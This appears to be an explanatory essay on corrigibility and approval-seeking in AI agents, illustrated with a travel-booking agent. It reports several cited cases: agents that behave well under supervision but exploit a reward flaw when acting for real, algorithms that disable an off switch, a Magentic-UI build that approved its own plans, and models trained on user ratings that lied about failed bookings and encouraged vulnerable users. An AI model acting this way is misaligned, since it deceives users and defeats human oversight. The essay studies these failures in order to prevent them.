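In one of their examples, a supervisor checks the agent in a simulation. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in the simulation or for real. In the simulation, it earns 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. For real, it earns 2 and 3 respectively. If it chooses the real task, the supervisor simulates its policy first. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the setting it didn't choose, so it experiences both.

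The table shows what four algorithms learned in every one of 100 training runs, with an honest policy for comparison. The average rewards follow from the rules:

| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
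| Evolution strategies | Real | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Real | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Q-learning values the real task as if it could exploit the flaw freely, so it keeps choosing that task and the supervisor keeps aborting it. Virtual Sarsa makes the same mistake because it estimates future reward from the action its own policy would have taken. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happened, learns that the real task ends badly and switches to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep the versions with the highest total reward. They find a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw once the supervisor lets it start the real task.

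Evolution strategies get the most reward here but behave the worst. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

An editable plan gives the user a similar preview. An agent could learn to show her a plan she will accept and then do something else. GRPO compares whole runs by their rewards, so it is probably closer to evolution strategies than to Q-learning, although Langlois and Everitt didn't test it. Comparing each accepted plan with the agent's actions would help catch an agent that departs from its plan.

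It would also be a mistake for an agent to ignore every change to its actions. In a second test, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but doing so made many of its later moves random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it. In a third test, an agent could disable an off switch to avoid interruptions, and the same two algorithms left the switch alone. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The developer has to decide which changes the agent should take into account.

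### Why an uncertain agent accepts correction

Q-learning tolerates interruptions because its value estimates don't account for them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls this approach "ignorance" and contrasts it with "uncertainty", in which the agent doesn't know exactly what the person wants and learns it from her. Researchers model such an agent with assistance games, in which it tries to maximise the person's reward without being told what it is.

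Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a simple assistance game. The agent can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the person stop it. If $U$ is the action's value to her and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows it, the benefit of proposing it first is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Suppose the agent thinks a booking has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to the traveller and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Booking at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the agent shows her the booking first and she stops it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.8. The agent gains 0.4 by letting her correct it, so it has no reason to hide the booking or get around her approval. This gain is the value of information, because the agent learns from her decision whether the booking is good.

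People also make mistakes. If the traveller makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, showing her the booking is worth $0.8 - 1.2e$, which beats booking at once only if $e$ is below one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and a bell-shaped belief about $U$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. They get

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot\pi(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

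where $\dot\pi$ measures how steeply her willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and her decisions reflect what is good for her. The second is what her corrections would cost if they were random. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be wrong to offer the toddler an off switch.

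Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. A travel-booking agent with no idea what anyone wanted, for example, would be easy to correct but nearly useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with too much uncertainty creates less value, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### Confident and wrong

The argument for accepting correction weakens if the agent becomes confident too early. Say the agent now believes that the booking has a 99% chance of being good. Booking at once seems worth 0.97, and showing it to the traveller first seems worth $0.99 - 1.01e$. The agent will skip her approval if it thinks her error rate $e$ is above about 2%.

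If the true chance is still 80% and she errs 10% of the time, showing her the booking is worth 0.68 and booking at once is worth 0.4. An overconfident agent that books at once therefore leaves her 0.28 worse off. An agent could easily become this overconfident by counting every unchanged plan as approval when she hadn't read most of them.

A wrong model of what the person wants can be worse, because the agent uses that model to interpret her corrections. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent mistakes the loss of 50 for a gain of 54. It then takes the risky option whatever the person tells it. In half of these cases the risky option is actually worth −50, which lowers the average result across all cases by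 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent has no incentive to obey it. If the developers hard-code the agent to obey, the person can average 0.9 by choosing the safe option and switching off a faulty agent. But if the agent can find a path that avoids the point where the switch works, the average is negative again.

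One such hard-coded rule requires the user to accept a plan before it starts, but a development version of Magentic-UI got around it by approving its own actions. The default version withstood malicious web pages, but that doesn't show how an agent trained to avoid edits would behave.

Even an agent with the right goal may have a reason to resist correction if it knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies such cases, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises its result as showing that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. For example, a traveller might try to switch to a morning flight that the agent knows is full. The agent should tell her, but the simple game has no message for that. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things,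 that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.

The agent may also have another way to learn what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of another way to learn as a third condition on the result, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational person.

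*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore makes deference a separate objective, so that deference doesn't depend on the agent being unsure. It also proves that accepting correction and benefiting the person are logically independent. An agent could accept every edit and still book terrible trips, so a developer has to measure each separately.

Assistance games have moved beyond toy problems. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a system that helped effectively in a Minecraft environment with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. This is good evidence that agents can act usefully when they are very uncertain about a goal, but weaker evidence about whether a confident agent would still accept correction.

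### Models that learned to manipulate their users

An agent trained to maximise a person's approval has a reason to influence what she thinks of its proposal, whereas the agent in the off-switch game tries to find out what she thinks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how this can happen by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

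In one experiment, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, or carried on as if it had never tried to book.

In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as drug use, and only some of them rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from context and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) detected no difference between this model and the original.

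Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the trained model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

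Similar behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are all small by current standards, and the simulated users were designed to respond to manipulation, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach but not how often real users give it.

Meta later trained a model on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined rewards for helpfulness and safety with a reward based on the heart emoji that people sometimes add to a chatbot's replies. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart reward had a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on hearts, models began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" This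 is much milder than deceiving vulnerable people, but it confirms that real feedback can teach a model to seek approval even when its work gets worse.

Han and colleagues address this by balancing the rewards. They judged the lower weight a reasonable compromise, although it only reduced the problem. *RLHS* (2025) instead delays the evaluator's judgement until after a simulation of the advice's consequences. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this left users better off than training on immediate feedback did, and satisfaction stayed high.

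For the traveller, the equivalent would be to ask her for a rating after the trip. If the agent falsely told her that her flight was booked, she might give it a good rating at once, but not after she had been to the airport. But the later rating would arrive too late to save that trip, and a developer would have to wait weeks to train on it.

### Auditing plans that nobody edited

Outcome rewards work only if the developer learns the outcomes, and people seldom check the outcome of an unedited plan. One remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted plans, including unedited ones, by comparing the final booking with what the user needed. At the illustrative success rates given earlier, an audit of 50 unedited plans would find about 20 failures among vague plans and 5 among specific ones. If edit cost falls while audited failures rise, the agent has learned to avoid edits.

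This kind of audit seems untested on agents' plans. The nearest practical evidence comes from Cursor, which found through monitoring that Composer was asking questions instead of acting. Jackson and colleagues also report that, in a live comparison, an updated Composer drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages and 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code. The second figure is better evidence of improvement, because users may stop complaining for many reasons but have usually had some chance to run the code they keep.

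Language models are cheap to use as auditors, but Williams and colleagues found that they often missed subtle problems in the booking setting, including attempts to talk users out of a trip. An auditor with access to the tool's error message and the final booking is much more likely to catch such problems.

A simple random sample could also miss an agent that misbehaves with only a few people. If 2% of users are susceptible, a sample of 100 users has about a 13% chance of including none of them, and even if the agent failed with every susceptible user, the overall failure rate would rise by at most two percentage points. A developer should take extra samples from groups more likely to be at risk, such as users who never edit a plan or who always give good ratings.
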